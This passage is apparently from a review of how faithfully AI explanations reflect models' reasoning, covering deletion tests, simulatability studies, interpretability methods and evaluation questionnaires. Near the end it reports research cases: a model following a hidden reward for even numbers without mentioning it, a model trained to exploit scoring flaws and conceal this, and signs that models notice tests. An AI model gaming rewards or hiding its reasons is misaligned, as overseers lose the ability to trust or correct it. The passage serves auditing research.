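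In a problem about a download, the correct step was a sentence in which Qwen-3 wrote that it would break the problem into parts. After the researchers removed that sentence, the new sentence at the target point began "Let me break it down step by step." The target sentence changed because the model had written a replacement for the removed sentence in its place. This change does not show that the model had used the removed sentence to write the original target sentence.

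The test can also miss information that a model uses. In a problem about sheep, the target step calculates that Charleston has 4 times 20 sheep. At least half of the participants chose the step stating that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. This answer was counted as wrong because removing the step made no difference, but the same fact also appeared in the problem and in the sentence just before the target. The participants may have identified the right information and been marked wrong because the model had other copies of it. Deletion tests on credit scores have the same weakness when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty.

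Another difficulty arises when the model always chooses the most probable word. Suppose that, with the opening words in place, the next word has a 41 per cent chance of being "Wait" and a 40 per cent chance of being "Therefore". If removing the opening words reverses the two probabilities, the model will write a completely different sentence even though the probabilities have barely changed. The removal did cause the change, as Levy and colleagues intend, but comparing the sentences exaggerates the size of its effect.

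A better test would also replace each sentence with a paraphrase and compare the model's probabilities across many runs. If removing a sentence changed a later step but paraphrasing it did not, the content probably mattered. If both changed the later step equally, the wording probably mattered. It would also help to test people on text written by a person, since Levy and colleagues attribute the poor scores to the unusual way models use language.

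These objections do not justify the everyday reading of reasoning text. People were asked which sentence's removal would change the target, and they could hardly tell, even with a hint. Levy and colleagues could reply that a model whose next sentence depends on "Okay, let's see" is using language in a way people don't expect, which is their main conclusion. But the experiment does not show that people misunderstand which facts a model used. It measured effects on the next sentence, not on the final answer, which both models got right on every problem.

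### Whether self-explanations help to predict a model

An explanation could misdescribe the steps a model took but still show which facts its answer depended on. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations show this by measuring how much they help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. Earlier researchers often planted a misleading cue in a question, such as a suggested answer, and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned it. Those tests have become less informative because such cues influence newer models less often.

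For example, a model reads a description of a patient, judges whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. A second language model, the predictor, then sees a similar patient from the same dataset and predicts what the first model will answer. The predictor makes one prediction knowing only the first patient and the first model's answer, and another after also reading the explanation. Except in a set of moral dilemmas, the two cases in each pair differed in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. Using real cases avoided the unnatural inputs that spoil many deletion tests.

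If *A* is the share of correct predictions, the normalized simulatability gain is

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_{\text{with explanation}}-A_{\text{without explanation}}}{1-A_{\text{without explanation}}}$$

The top of the fraction is the improvement in accuracy, and the bottom is the largest improvement possible. A value of 1 means that explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means they did not help, and a negative value means they made predictions worse. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5 to 82.05 per cent, so the gain is 9.55/27.5, which means that explanations removed about 35 per cent of the errors.

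Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, income, jobs, bank marketing and moral dilemmas, and averaged the results over five predictors. The table shows ten of the models. The last number in a Qwen or Gemma model's name is its size in billions of parameters. The final column shows how often all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call such explanations highly misleading.

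| Model | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Normalized gain | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
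| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Explanations helped for all 18 models. The very small models gained least, but beyond a modest size, larger models did not reliably explain themselves better. Gemma 3 4B, one of the smaller models, had the highest gain, at 36.5 per cent.

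The gain varied widely by topic. It was 43 per cent for cases of diabetes but only 6 per cent for the moral dilemmas, in which a self-driving car must choose whom to hit. For Gemma 3 12B, it was −30 per cent on these dilemmas, so a predictor would have done better without the explanations. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men.

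About 7 per cent of explanations from the leading models were highly misleading, compared with 13 to 15 per cent from the smallest. "Highly misleading" may be too strong a label, because it does not require the predictors to have been right before they read the explanation, so some of these cases may just have been hard to predict. Models also sometimes give different answers to the same question, and no explanation could help a predictor foresee this. Mayne and colleagues estimated that this inconsistency limited the possible gain to 78 per cent for Qwen 3 32B and 91 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, so it accounts for only part of the shortfall.

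### How much of the gain comes from self-knowledge

A plausible explanation might help a predictor even if it contained no information specific to the model. When a model kept its original answer, predictors without explanations wrongly expected it to change in between 17 and 39 per cent of cases, depending on the predictor. Explanations reduced this to between 12 and 20 per cent, but any sensible argument for the original answer might have had a similar effect.

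Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each self-explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9 per cent with their own explanations and 31.7 per cent with the replacements. Self-explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

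In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised the employee's short time in the job, while Claude emphasised low pay, a junior position, age and education. When the employee had more education and had stayed longer, the two models disagreed. All five predictors correctly predicted a model's answer when they read that model's own explanation, and got it wrong when they read the other model's.

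The advantage is consistent but small. About nine tenths of the gain remained when the explanation came from another model, so a model that knew only the case and the answer could supply most of what helped the predictors. The models' explanations of their own answers could still be true, since different models may rely on similar features.

Even the remaining tenth need not come from a model observing its own computation. Suppose a model has learned that people who have just started a job often leave. This belief could affect its prediction and, separately, the reason it writes when someone asks for one. The explanation would then help predict later answers without being a report of how the model reached the first one.

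Good predictions are therefore stronger evidence about what an answer depends on than about the process that produced it. Someone who wrongly believed that Claude adds by carrying the 1 would still predict most of its sums correctly, because carrying and the model's own method usually give the same result. Mayne and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict behaviour on related inputs, which is closer to what other researchers call simulatability.

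The predictors were also language models, and the two strongest benefited least from explanations. They were right 78 to 79 per cent of the time without explanations and improved by about 5 percentage points with them, while the other three improved by 11 or 12. People may benefit even less. In the small study in which 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers, explanations raised their accuracy by 2 points.

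Still, the results are evidence against dismissing self-explanations altogether. They also give some reason to doubt that training on people's ratings makes explanations less faithful. Mayne and colleagues tested Olmo 3, an open model, at several stages of training. Their results suggest that its explanations may have become more informative during the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Those stages include more than training on ratings, so ratings could still have a harmful effect that the other training outweighs.

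### People who misreport their own reasons

People also give convincing but wrong explanations for their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked whether it might have mattered, nearly everyone said no.

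In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions that seemed unrelated. Those who had learned "ocean–moon", for instance, were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Such pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10 to 20 per cent on average. Students who named Tide explained that it was the best-known brand, that their mothers used it or that they liked the box.

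Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people often have no direct access to the causes of their choices, so they explain them using common ideas about why anyone would make such choices. As evidence, they pointed out that people who only hear about a situation tend to give the same reasons as the people in it. For example, participants in experiments on emergencies were less likely to help when others were present, but denied that the others had affected them. People who only read a description of the experiments also thought that the presence of others would make no difference.

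The model that judged the sentence about David Silva behaved much like the shoppers. In both cases an option's position influenced the choice, but the model's explanation was about football and the shoppers' was about the quality of the stockings. Anthropic's account of the addition example also resembles Nisbett and Wilson's theory, because in both, the explanation comes from general knowledge of how people explain such things.

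The experiments do not show that people are usually wrong about their reasons. The stockings were identical, so shoppers had no difference in quality to report. Critics also objected that only researchers who could compare many shoppers could see the effect of position, while each shopper saw just one arrangement. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people's reasons are often correct, but thought this was because common ideas about causes are often correct. Likewise, a language model's explanations might be better for diabetes than for moral dilemmas because what people write about diabetes more closely matches what the model relies on.

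In Nisbett and Wilson's examples, people explained their own choices no better than outsiders did, whereas in the experiments by Mayne and colleagues, models explained themselves a little better than other models could. The studies used very different measures, so they do not establish that models have better self-knowledge than people.

The parallel is weaker for reasoning text. Fyshe writes in *Unreliable narrators* that when people think out loud, their words usually match their thoughts, but that this is not true of language models. Nisbett and Wilson's participants were explaining a choice after making it, not thinking out loud. In 1980, the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people are much more accurate when they say what they are thinking during a task than when they explain their behaviour afterwards.

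Models may not show the same pattern. For the Qwen 3 models, Mayne and colleagues found that explanations written for the user helped predictors more than reasoning text did. The reasoning text was more than five times as long, so its useful parts may have been harder to find. It also differs from a person's thinking aloud because the model uses the text to reach its answer, while the person could have continued the same thoughts silently. A sentence in the reasoning text can therefore affect the model's answer for reasons that have little to do with what the sentence tells a reader.

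Researchers can ask a model the same question thousands of times with the options in a different order, so they can check whether position affected a particular answer without relying on the model's explanation. Nisbett and Wilson could not do this with shoppers, because someone who has inspected four pairs of stockings cannot choose again with no memory of the first time.

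## How much a readable explanation may leave out

Researchers can also record a model's whole computation, which nobody can do with a shopper. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call this record the "straightforward explanation" of an output. It lists every number the network computed between the input and the output. Anyone who repeated the arithmetic would get the same result, so the record proves that the network returns that output for that input.

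A complete record of a model's calculations would be as faithful as an explanation can be, but hardly anyone could use it. A language model with a billion weights does roughly a billion multiplications for each word. A person who checked one per second without sleeping would need almost 32 years to check those for a single word. Even then, she could not predict what the model would do with a different text, because the record covers only one input.

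The companion paper *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes the central oddity of studying neural networks, which is that researchers know every weight and can change any of them, yet don't understand the system. The paper borrows three levels of description from the neuroscientist David Marr: what a computation is for, which steps achieve it, and how a machine carries out those steps. The complete record belongs to the third level, and people mostly want the first two. An explanation at those levels has to compress the record, much as a short formula and a starting position can replace a long list of a pendulum's positions. But compression alone is not enough, since zipping a file makes it smaller without making it easier to understand.

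### Why an omission is not always a fault

If a complete account of a large network is too long to use, every usable account leaves something out. A critic therefore has to show that the missing part matters, which requires a standard for which omissions are acceptable.

The argument does not cover models small enough to read in full. The table of four probabilities is a complete account of the loan program, and a loan officer could learn it in a minute. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that simple models are often as accurate as opaque ones, and that people should use the simple ones for important decisions. Where she is right, people don't need to rely on a partial explanation. But most developers think only large networks are accurate enough for tasks such as translation.

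A standard also has to cover false statements. The London Underground map leaves out the streets, and it also draws winding tunnels as straight lines. Philosophers call this kind of deliberate distortion an idealization. It is false in detail but helps people understand a system, and many explanations of neural networks are false in a similar way.

### Virtues that are supposed to indicate truth

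Ayonrinde and Jaburi's list of explanatory virtues is one possible standard for explanations of what happens inside a network. Psychologists such as Lombrozo study the properties people like in an explanation, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi count a property as a virtue only if it makes an explanation more likely to be true. They use "explanatory values" for whatever properties researchers happen to prefer. They drew up the list partly because two teams had studied the same small task and published explanations that both seemed valid but contradicted each other.

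To be a candidate at all, an explanation must be about the network itself, refer to real parts of it, trace a chain of causes and make predictions that could turn out wrong. The complete record passes on all four counts. The virtues then rank the candidates, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider three of them most important. The first is simplicity. The second is fruitfulness, which is how well an explanation predicts data that nobody had when it was proposed. The third comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who argued that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that tinkering with it makes it worse. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation *E* as hard to vary if no small edit raises the score

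$$hv(E)=\log P(\text{data}\mid E)-k(E)$$

where *k(E)* is the explanation's complexity. Suppose that the rule "the program refuses anyone whose debt exceeds half her income" takes 20 bits to write down, and that the logarithm of the probability it gives to the program's past decisions is −30. Its score is −50. An exception for one named applicant adds 12 bits and improves the fit by 5, so the score falls to −57. The exception "unless she earns more than 100,000" also adds 12 bits but improves the fit by 20, so the score rises to −42. By this measure, the rule was right to leave out the first exception and wrong to leave out the second.

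The complete record does badly on all three virtues. It compresses nothing, predicts nothing new, and is easy to vary, since one weight can be changed slightly without much effect on the network's performance.

The score settles whether each detail should be left out, but the result may not suit the person who asked for the explanation. An exception that affects one applicant in ten thousand will rarely justify the extra bits needed to describe it, even though it may be the whole reason for that applicant's refusal. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that people with different purposes may weigh the virtues differently, and they regard how to measure simplicity as an open question. Explanations can rank differently depending on whether simplicity is measured by the number of things they assume, their length, or the length of the shortest program that generates them.

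Simplicity is also a sign that an explanation is true only if the network does something simple. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this conjecture the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism". It holds that if what a network has learned works on new cases, people can understand the procedure. They argue that the study of networks' internal workings can succeed only if the conjecture is true. Researchers have been able to write down the procedures that some networks learned, but this does not establish that large language models generally learn such procedures.

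The method that Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider most promising, the compact proof, measures how much an explanation's omissions matter. Jason Gross and colleagues introduced it in 2024. Researchers use an explanation to prove that a network's accuracy on a task is at least a certain figure. Running the network on every possible input gives the exact accuracy but the longest possible proof, and a good explanation allows a much shorter one. Researchers must assume the worst about anything the explanation doesn't cover, so an important omission lowers the accuracy they can guarantee, while a trivial one hardly changes it. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger models.

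### Useful falsehoods

The philosopher Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, offers a different standard in response to critics who call explanations such as LIME's mere rationalizations. Because the network does not compute LIME's simple linear formula, and the two sometimes give different results, these critics conclude that LIME gives people only a false impression of understanding.

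Fleisher accepts both facts but rejects the conclusion, because scientists learn from models with the same two defects. The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, relates a gas's pressure and volume to its quantity and temperature. It falsely assumes that molecules do not interact, and its predictions fail at high pressure. Yet learning it improves a student's understanding of gases. Biologists simplify even more when they explain why vampire bats feed regurgitated blood to hungry neighbours. The standard explanation of how this habit evolved treats it as a repeated game between two players and assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually.

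Fleisher gives three signs that help to distinguish an idealization from a plain mistake. An idealization makes the model simple enough to grasp, marks factors that make no difference, and directs attention to one causal pattern among many. He finds all three in LIME, which gives a short formula, sets the unimportant features to zero, and considers only small changes to the input. A loan applicant, for example, is helped more by learning that a slightly higher income would change the decision than by learning that an enormous change in her debts would. Fleisher adds that the signs are not conclusive, since a false model can also be simple, and that a good model must predict well too.

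The second sign works less well for LIME than for physics. According to Fleisher, a scientist marks a factor as irrelevant by giving it an obviously false value, and any competent reader understands this. For example, no one takes the bat model's infinite number of bats literally. But a zero next to "debt" on a LIME chart doesn't look false. The applicant may well think the program ignores her debt, when the zero means only that small changes in her debt would hardly affect the result.

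Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, makes a related objection. She writes that the gas law succeeds mainly because its intended audience knows enough physics to see where it simplifies, whereas many people who receive explanations of AI systems know little about how those systems work. She also points out that idealizations can fail. In 2021, the Dutch health institute modelled nitrogen pollution and, to save computing time, assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres. The model let nitrogen from farms spread much further, so farms got a disproportionate share of the blame. The assumption was later dropped. In Sullivan's view, Fleisher shows that methods like LIME are meant to idealize in the same way as the gas law, but not that they succeed.

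Sullivan suggests several tests of whether they do. One is to remove any or all of the features that an explanation treats as irrelevant and check that the model's decision stays the same. This resembles the sufficiency test for rationales, but it is based on the decision rather than the probability. In the loan program, the applicant scores 0.8 with both features, 0.5 with only her low income and 0.4 with only her high debt, so the result depends on the probability at which the bank starts refusing people.

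| The bank refuses at | "Because of your low income" | "Because of your high debt" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 or more | Fails | Fails |
| 0.45 or more | Passes | Fails |
| 0.35 or more | Passes | Passes |

In the first row, only an explanation that names both features passes. In the last row, either feature would be enough for a refusal, so both short explanations pass. Each would still mislead an applicant who wanted to know what to change. If she heard only about her income and found a better job, the bank would refuse her again because of her debt. Whether an omission is harmless depends on what she plans to do with the explanation, so Sullivan's framework starts with the explanation's purpose.

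Fleisher considers the worry that people can't distinguish a useful idealization from a just-so story. He replies that scientists also know bats and subatomic particles only through models, and that they judge these models by their predictions. He concedes that current methods often disagree about which features matter, so many of their explanations may not yet deserve trust. His reply works for researchers, who can test predictions, but an applicant who has received one letter can't test them. Sullivan therefore wants designers to tell users that an explanation is simplified and to check that they understand its limits.

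### Labels for parts of a network

Researchers' own preferences can mislead them too. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) argues that researchers choose examples that look compelling and end up fitting their methods to human intuition. Studying a network's internal components does not remove this problem, because someone still has to describe what each component does.

The usual starting point is an activation, the list of numbers that a network holds at one layer while it processes one word. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few items in a large dictionary of patterns. Its training rewards accurate rebuilding with few patterns, whether or not a person can make sense of them. A person or a language model then names each pattern based on the passages where it is most active.

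Suppose the twenty passages that activate one pattern most strongly are all apologies. The simple label "apology" covers them all, but the pattern may also be weakly active in thousands of formal letters that apologise for nothing. Someone who asks what the twenty passages have in common is looking for a broad rule, and people looking for one tend to overlook exceptions, as Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder found with the imaginary vehicles. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call cases like this "interpretability illusions" and cite examples going back to 2021, in which explanations of a network seemed plausible but turned out to be incomplete or made up.

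In 2023, researchers at OpenAI automated the labelling of model components and scored each label by how well it predicted the component's activity in other text. That is a better test than whether the label sounds right. But the researchers warned that a label can score well by naming something that often occurs alongside what the component responds to, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) recount in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Such a label may fail on different data.

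An intervention is a harder test of an explanation. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Using the same method that traced how the model added 36 and 59, they found a component for "Texas" that became active before the model answered "Austin". This suggests the model first worked out the state and then its capital, much as a person would. That explanation is attractive, but it could easily have been false, because the model might have learned to associate Dallas directly with Austin, with "Texas" active only because it is related to both.

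Replacing "Texas" with another state should change the answer if the model uses "Texas" to find the capital, but not if it goes straight from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" component with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If it had still answered "Austin", they would have had to reject the explanation that it uses "Texas", however sensible that sounded.

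Šekrst and Geld treat this as the best available standard, with one reservation. The components belong to a substitute network that the researchers trained to imitate Claude in a more readable form, and it might reach the same outputs in a different way. This concern is limited because the answer "Sacramento" came from Claude itself, and a badly mistaken substitute would tend to predict changes that did not occur. The greater drawback is that each question requires a lot of human work.

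### Turning activations into sentences

In May 2026, Anthropic published a cheaper way to get readable accounts of activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, adapt two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and produces an activation from them. Training rewards the pair for bringing the second activation close to the first. If *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* the reconstructed one and *h̄* the average of all activations, the fraction of variance explained is

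$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0. If returning the average gave a mean squared error of 10 and the reconstructions gave 3, the score would be 0.7. Anthropic's systems for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8. The score measures only how closely the reconstructed activations match the originals, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that 70 per cent of the text is true.

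The formula also doesn't require readable English. When the researchers started from unmodified copies, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so they first trained both copies on summaries of ordinary texts, in which Claude had guessed what a model reading each text would be processing. A penalty in later training kept the verbalizer close to that style. The two copies could still have developed a code hidden in the English, but paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered the scores only slightly.

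The researchers tested some descriptions by editing them. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet about someone who "saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". The description of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, as if the model had planned the rhyme. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted the original result from the edited one and added the difference to Claude's activation there. About half the time, the line then ended with "mouse" or "house". Some of the other lines were garbled. Replacing Claude's activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect.

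An edit that inserts "mouse" might make that word more likely even if the model had no plan. Another of the team's experiments avoids this problem. A user asked Claude for an odd number, but the instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Claude nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers edited the description so that even numbers were penalised, Claude became much more likely to give an odd number. The edit never mentioned odd numbers, so it must have affected something that the choice depended on. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it in the public version of the model.

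### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld object that a description can give the reconstructor enough information without explaining what the activation does. In their example, an activation is described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the activation and may be enough to reconstruct it, while the second part is the explanation. Replacing that explanation with a claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction. A false explanation that changed the reconstruction very little would therefore score as well as a true one.

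Anthropic's own data partly support this. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, deleting true ones harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which suggests that truth helps. But deleting false claims on a related subject also did more harm than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld point out that a score that rewarded closeness to the subject rather than truth would produce this result. All of these claims were also about the text Claude was reading, not about what Claude was doing with it, which is what an explanation is supposed to add.

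Outside researchers have since tested how inaccurate a description can be and still score well. They trained the same kind of system on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and varied the summaries used to prepare it. In one version, every summary ended by saying that Carthage must be destroyed. Training soon removed the sentence, which took up space without helping. In another version, Claude filled the summaries with false statements. The resulting system scored 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one prepared normally, although only 0.7 per cent of its claims about the text were correct. The normally prepared system's share of correct claims fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent during training, even as its reconstructions improved.

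A likely reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the text's last word correctly, and that word seems to account for much of the reconstruction. Qwen2.5-7B is also far weaker than Claude. For Claude Opus 4.6, about 64 per cent of claims about a text's theme and about 24 per cent of claims about its details were correct. Still, a score that barely differs between the two Qwen systems isn't enough to establish that a description is accurate.

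Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call false claims a key limitation of the descriptions and do not treat the reconstruction score as proof of accuracy. They recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and use them mainly to suggest hypotheses. In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, and descriptions from well before the answer referred to the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers confirmed the resulting hypothesis by searching the training data, where they found prompts that somebody had translated into English while leaving the answers in the original language.

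Šekrst and Geld reply that this kind of confirmation is missing where people most want the method. For example, developers want to know whether a model registers that it is being tested when it doesn't mention this. The descriptions referred to testing in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 standard tests, and on seven of these the model never mentioned it. In ordinary programming sessions, the descriptions referred to testing in 4 per cent of transcripts. The references also became rarer when the researchers made the test questions more realistic. Something in the model evidently differs between tests and ordinary use, but the results don't establish that the model believes it is being tested, because an activation that responded only to artificial wording would show the same differences.

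The best evidence that descriptions can also explain a model's behaviour comes from an experiment in which the researchers already knew the cause. They used a version of Claude that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scores its replies, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to find out why the model did odd things, such as putting chocolate in recipes. Agents could find the cause without the training data when they could read the descriptions, but not reliably when they used sparse autoencoders. Some descriptions correctly explained the odd behaviour by referring to it as a known bias of the scoring system. The descriptions can therefore contain true explanations, but the experiment does not show how an auditor would recognise them in a model that had not been deliberately trained to hide something.

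Fraser-Taliente and colleagues list further limits. The verbalizer is a complete language model, so it may add inferences of its own to what the activation contains, and nobody can trace a sentence back to a particular part of the activation. Some information may be impossible for a model to put into words. Each system also reads a single layer, and the choice of layer affects what the descriptions include. In the experiment with the planted secret, descriptions from a later layer mentioned the individual biases but not the scoring system behind them. A description also covers what a model represents at one point, not the procedure that produced it. While Claude was adding 36 and 59, a description might correctly mention 95 but leave out both of the paths Claude used to compute it.

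## Choosing tests for an explanation method

People can rate a method's explanations highly but do badly when they use them to predict what the model will do. Evaluators therefore need to know what each test measures before choosing which to run.

### What a satisfaction scale measures

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) provides a ready-made questionnaire called the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. People rate their agreement with eight statements on a five-point scale. Five statements are about whether they understand from the explanation how the tool works, and whether the explanation is satisfying, detailed enough, complete and useful for their goals. The other three are about whether the explanation shows them how to use the tool, how accurate the tool is and when to trust it.

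Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as how well users feel they understand the system. None of the eight statements on their satisfaction scale covers whether the explanation describes the system accurately, and most users could not judge that.

The evidence for the scale is thin. At a meeting of explainable-AI researchers, 35 people judged whether each statement was essential for measuring satisfaction, useful or unnecessary. Hoffman and colleagues then dropped a ninth statement, about irrelevant details, because many people found it confusing. Next, eight volunteers used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasts and phone directions. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30, a large difference, but with so few people it was only marginally significant. (Eight five-point statements can add up to only 40, so the volunteers probably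 used a different version.)

The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and errors, so the ratings cannot show which of these faults people noticed. According to one, computers forecast a hurricane's path by looking up where earlier hurricanes from the same place usually went. Someone who knew nothing about weather models might find that satisfying. The study suggests that the scale can separate careful explanations of familiar technology from careless ones, but it did not test explanations computed from a model.

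Hoffman and colleagues hypothesize that satisfying explanations help people understand a system, and that understanding leads to appropriate trust and better performance. They recommend measuring satisfaction, understanding, trust and performance separately, and repeat this recommendation in the later version of their paper, *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023).

Higher ratings sometimes accompany better performance. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study with users, found that scores on a questionnaire about transparency, usability and simulatability correlated with both trust and performance. The researchers chose these three dimensions after seeing the answers, so the result needs to be replicated with new participants. The correlation also leaves open whether the explanations improved performance or people who did well gave higher ratings.

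People rate explanations partly on things they can judge for themselves. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) examined explanations describing a change that would have led to a different result. Satisfaction depended mostly on whether people found the change feasible and the explanation trustworthy and complete. If a loan applicant is told that she would have been accepted had she paid off her car, she can judge whether she could pay it off, but not whether the program would then accept her.

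### From tests without people to tests in real use

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* sorts tests into three levels by how close they come to real use:

- **Application-grounded:** The intended users do the real task, or part of it. Doctors might diagnose patients with a system's help, and researchers would compare the effect of its explanations with that of explanations written by people.
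- **Human-grounded:** Laypeople do a simpler task, such as choosing the better of two explanations or predicting an output. This costs less and allows for more participants.
- **Functionally-grounded:** Nobody takes part, and a formula stands in for the quality of the explanation. One example is the number of features that a rule uses.

Scoring explanations with a formula, without human participants, suits methods at an early stage and cases where an experiment on people would be unethical. But there should first be evidence that the formula measures something that matters to people. Counting the features in a rule, for instance, makes sense only if shorter rules are better explanations, and Fürnkranz and colleagues found that people did not consider shorter rules more plausible.

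The levels describe how realistic a test is, not which property it measures, and a more realistic test is not a better test of faithfulness. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language, uses "functionally-grounded" for tests of how well an explanation reflects the model. Deleting words and counting features are both on that level, although only deleting words tests faithfulness. Choosing the better of two explanations and predicting the model's output also share a level, but the first measures preference and the second measures simulatability.

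Researchers also have to decide which properties of an explanation matter. *What makes a good explanation?* (Confalonieri, Besold and colleagues, 2019) lists dimensions drawn up for a symposium, including an explanation's objective and subjective value, whether it is complete or compact, whether it is abstract or concrete, and whether it connects to concepts people already know. The list also covers counterfactuals and actions, fitting the explanation to the person, and legal requirements.

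The list is an agenda for discussion and includes no method for scoring its dimensions. It is mainly useful for showing that one overall rating would combine properties that can conflict. For example, a complete explanation cannot also be very compact, and one that satisfies a regulator may not suit the applicant. Lombrozo planned to argue that researchers should distinguish between the possible goals of an explanation, which is a good reason to settle the purpose before choosing a questionnaire.

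### An invented study

The following hypothetical study shows what the different measures can establish. A bank's neural network accepts or refuses loan applications. Researchers divide 300 people into three groups of 100, and everyone studies ten applications along with the network's decisions.

One group also sees an attribution for each decision. Another group sees attributions that the same method computed from a copy of the network with randomized weights. These list the same number of features in the same format. The last group sees no explanations. Everyone then predicts the real network's decisions on 20 new applications, half of them refusals, without further help.

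| Explanations during practice | Average satisfaction (1–7) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| From the real network | 5.6 | 71% |
| From the scrambled copy | 5.5 | 58% |
| None | – | 57% |

Suppose individual scores typically vary by 12 percentage points around their group's average, and individual ratings by 1.2 points. Then the real explanations improved predictions by 13 percentage points, give or take about 3, compared with the scrambled ones. The difference in satisfaction was 0.1 points, give or take about 0.3.

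The researchers can conclude from these figures that the real explanations helped people predict the network. Both groups with explanations read the same amount of text in the same format, so the improvement must come from information that depends on the trained weights. The researchers can also conclude that satisfaction ratings hardly reflected this information, because people were about as satisfied with explanations that taught them nothing useful. A real difference in satisfaction of up to about 0.4 points remains possible, so the ratings might reflect the information slightly.

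Without the scrambled explanations, the researchers would have had only a rating of 5.6 and an improvement from 57 to 71 per cent. They might easily have taken the high rating as further evidence that the method works. For this reason, Shymanski and colleagues object to studies that compare explanations only with no explanation, and recommend placebic text as a baseline. Scrambled attributions are a harder comparison because they name particular features and look as specific as the real ones.

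The figures do not show that the explanations are faithful. Suppose the network decides only by postcode, the explanations always cite income, and postcode and income point to the same decision in 71 of every 100 applications. Someone who believed the explanations and predicted every decision from income would still be right 71 per cent of the time.

To find out, the researchers would have to change an applicant's income but not her postcode and run the network again. If the decision never changed, the explanations would be false, even if people had used them to predict the network's decisions accurately. This test needs no participants, and neither does the randomization test, which checks whether the explanations change when the network's weights are scrambled.

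A poor result would have been just as ambiguous. If people had scored 58 per cent with the real explanations, the explanations might have been unfaithful, or accurate but too hard to use. The study also doesn't show whether the explanations would help a loan officer notice the network's mistakes, because no participant had to decide whether to accept its decisions.

### Choosing explanations by their ratings

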